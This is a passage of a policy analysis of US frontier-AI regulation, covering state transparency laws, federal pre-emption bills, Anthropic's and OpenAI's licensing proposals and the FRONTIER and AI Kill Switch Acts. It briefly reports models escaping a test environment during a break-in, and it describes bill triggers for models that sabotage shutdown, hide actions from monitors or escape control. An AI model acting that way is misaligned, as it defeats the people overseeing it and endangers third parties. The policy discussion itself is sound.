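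None of these three laws restricts which customers a developer may accept or refuse, though other laws might. New York came closest to regulating releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

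The laws can still affect access indirectly. If a developer's framework limits models above a certain level of cyber capability to vetted users, releasing such a model to everyone violates SB 53. The developer could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

A vague framework is also hard to violate. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing only a cursory description of its safety practices, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but wanted it to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models.

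An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not sue, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties in court under these provisions.

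### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pre-empt state laws, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

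Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more limited attempt in June 2026 with a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal transparency and auditing rules and, in exchange, pre-empted for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock considered the federal rules the best yet proposed but thought the pre-emption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

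In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The new bill has no three-year limit. It would give developers up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework but does not delay the start of pre-emption, so for some months no American law might require a framework.

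### Amodei's case for a power to block

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have the power to block a model's release. He wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws because the dangers were still unclear, and rules written too early might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. He wants a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which tests and certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

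Amodei proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party, which could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI-automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks in any of these areas, subject to "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

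The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious, and offers the power to block as a set of options. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
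- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models. In extreme cases it could restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic suggests several limits on this power. The agency might have to win a lawsuit before imposing any remedy, except for temporary measures against imminent dangers. It might also have to rely only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to hold models with equal capabilities to the same standard.

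The aircraft comparison supports Amodei's proposal less well than he suggests. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after letting Boeing's employees do much of the checking, and grounded the aircraft in 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. An AI evaluator could make similar mistakes. Outside testers examined Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within days. A licensing system would therefore also need the power to withdraw models after release, as the FAA can ground aircraft.

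### Agreements, general rules and a repeatable process

The Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements and keeps existing powers, such as export controls, in reserve. Its June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the White House Accord and the staged release of GPT-5.6 both depended on companies' consent. The best argument for this approach is that officials can revise an agreement in days, while Congress may take years to amend a statute, and the most capable models change every few months.

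The approach has a diplomatic drawback, because foreign customers cannot tell when the next restriction will come. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". The administration's view has not been entirely settled either. According to Bullock, senior officials had considered a mandatory licensing system like the one for new drugs.

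The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the June order violated the rule of law in four ways. People should be able to know the rules that bind them, but the public learned of the order from Anthropic. Developers had no reason to expect it, so they could not adjust their conduct before officials enforced it. Its legal basis was doubtful, and officials should act only where they have clear authority. Cato also says officials failed to treat like cases alike, because if cyber capability justified the restriction, other developers with similar models should have received letters too.

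The last objection is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which, by Anthropic's own account, had no equal at exploiting software flaws. Equal treatment also does not make a restriction wise. Officials could meet Cato's standard by using a clear statute to shut down every developer's best model. Cato wants Congress to write a framework, but its argument is more about how officials should act than about how much risk should justify a ban.

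While OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it said it was working towards "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's later *AI policy window* goes beyond a voluntary process and asks for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". It also says that if developers can't meet certain safety standards without slowing down, safety should come first.

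OpenAI's detailed blueprint is milder than that language. It would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore provide little protection.

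### The two bills of July 2026

On 23 July, members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government order restrictions on a model. Both have Republican and Democratic sponsors. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped from a test environment.

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could use it to decide who may use a model as well as whether anyone may. An order would normally develop in stages:

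1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
2. A provisional order takes effect. It has to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and Congress receives a copy within three days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after the request to decide. The Secretary must show the developer the evidence and prove that it is adequate.
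4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes new findings.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

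The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after an incident. The Secretary would have to find that a model had sabotaged a shutdown instruction, concealed its actions from a monitoring system or escaped control, or that its unintended conduct had killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing would not count. A company in OpenAI's position might try to use this exception by arguing that the break-in at Hugging Face was part of a test.

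A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. If the Secretary did not respond for five days, the request would count as denied, and the developer could seek review in the D.C. Circuit. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act in committee in early September, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework. Like the Remote Access Security Act, both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

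### Whom licensing would help

When Amodei published his essay, the Axios article *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The concern is reasonable, because an evaluation costs roughly the same whether a model has a million users or a hundred million, so it burdens smaller companies more. Large developers also have more staff to help write the standards, and a new competitor may have to wait for approval while established companies keep selling.

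The proposals try to limit this effect by exempting smaller companies. Republican Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A start-up that trains small models would have no new duties. But the bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A challenger with $100 million in annual sales that borrowed heavily to meet the spending threshold would therefore need annual audits that SB 53 does not require. The emergency power has no revenue threshold.

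A cautious regulator might refuse to license powerful open models because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. For developers that publish their weights, a refusal could be a greater obstacle than the cost. It would also remove some of the cheapest competition for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The case for licensing is that people who don't use a model still bear much of its risk. A hacker who uses a model to shut down a hospital harms patients who never agreed to the developer's terms and cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer competitor. Developers racing to release models also have a reason to cut testing short, and a common rule lets a company test carefully without losing customers to one that doesn't. These arguments justify licensing only for dangers as serious as the four that Amodei lists. For ordinary harms, licensing could easily do more damage by delaying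 releases and reducing competition than it would prevent.

Favouritism can also occur without a licensing system. Officials had a say in who got early access to GPT-5.6 even though no such system existed. Licensing would at least give a rejected company a decision it could challenge.

### What it would have taken to withdraw Fable 5

The proposals would have set very different conditions for withdrawing Fable 5 on 12 June:

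| Approach | What the government would have needed | Could it have withdrawn Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| The administration's | Anthropic's consent, or an existing power | Yes, through the disputed export order |
| Cato's principles | Clear authority, a rule known in advance and equal treatment | Not without a new law |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No power to block, whatever CAISI found | No |
| Anthropic's proposal, with its strictest limits | One of the four violations, then a court order | Probably not |
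| FRONTIER Act | A preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Perhaps, for up to 45 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A finding that the model had caused major harm, deceived its monitors or escaped control | No |

Under Anthropic's proposal, Amazon's report would not have been enough, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and could not have served as the independent evaluator. The government would have needed another evaluator to examine the bypass and conclude that Fable posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought those safeguards were extremely strong. The proposal would probably have protected Anthropic's own model, which is convenient for the company, although it published the proposal before the order. Requiring an independent evaluation could also be dangerous if a bypass were as serious as officials believed,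 because a careful evaluation takes time.

The FRONTIER Act deals better with that problem. Under it, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order the same evening without a technical assessment, but he would have had to explain what the danger was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and why there was no time for Anthropic to fix the bypass first.

A final order would have been hard to justify on the public evidence. Lutnick would have had to find that a few known vulnerabilities and one demonstration created a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have pointed out that cheaper models produced the same results. The bill is ambiguous on whether this matters. It covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which seems to exclude help that any public model gives. But a separate exemption for public information covers only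 information available from a source other than an AI model.

Mythos 5 is a better fit. If officials suspected one of Anthropic's partners of links to China, and could show that its access created an imminent catastrophic risk, they could have cut off that partner without stopping the rest of the programme.

The bill would have given customers less access to the courts than they had in June. Courts could not have reviewed a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a constitutional claim. An order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, while the actual order ended on 30 June. A judge would have had to dismiss most of Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable 5 immediately.

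The FRONTIER Act also might not have stopped Lutnick from sending his original letter. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, and a developer could sue to block any other measure taken on that ground. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models. A future Secretary who could not prove an imminent catastrophe could cite that lesser risk and use export controls again.
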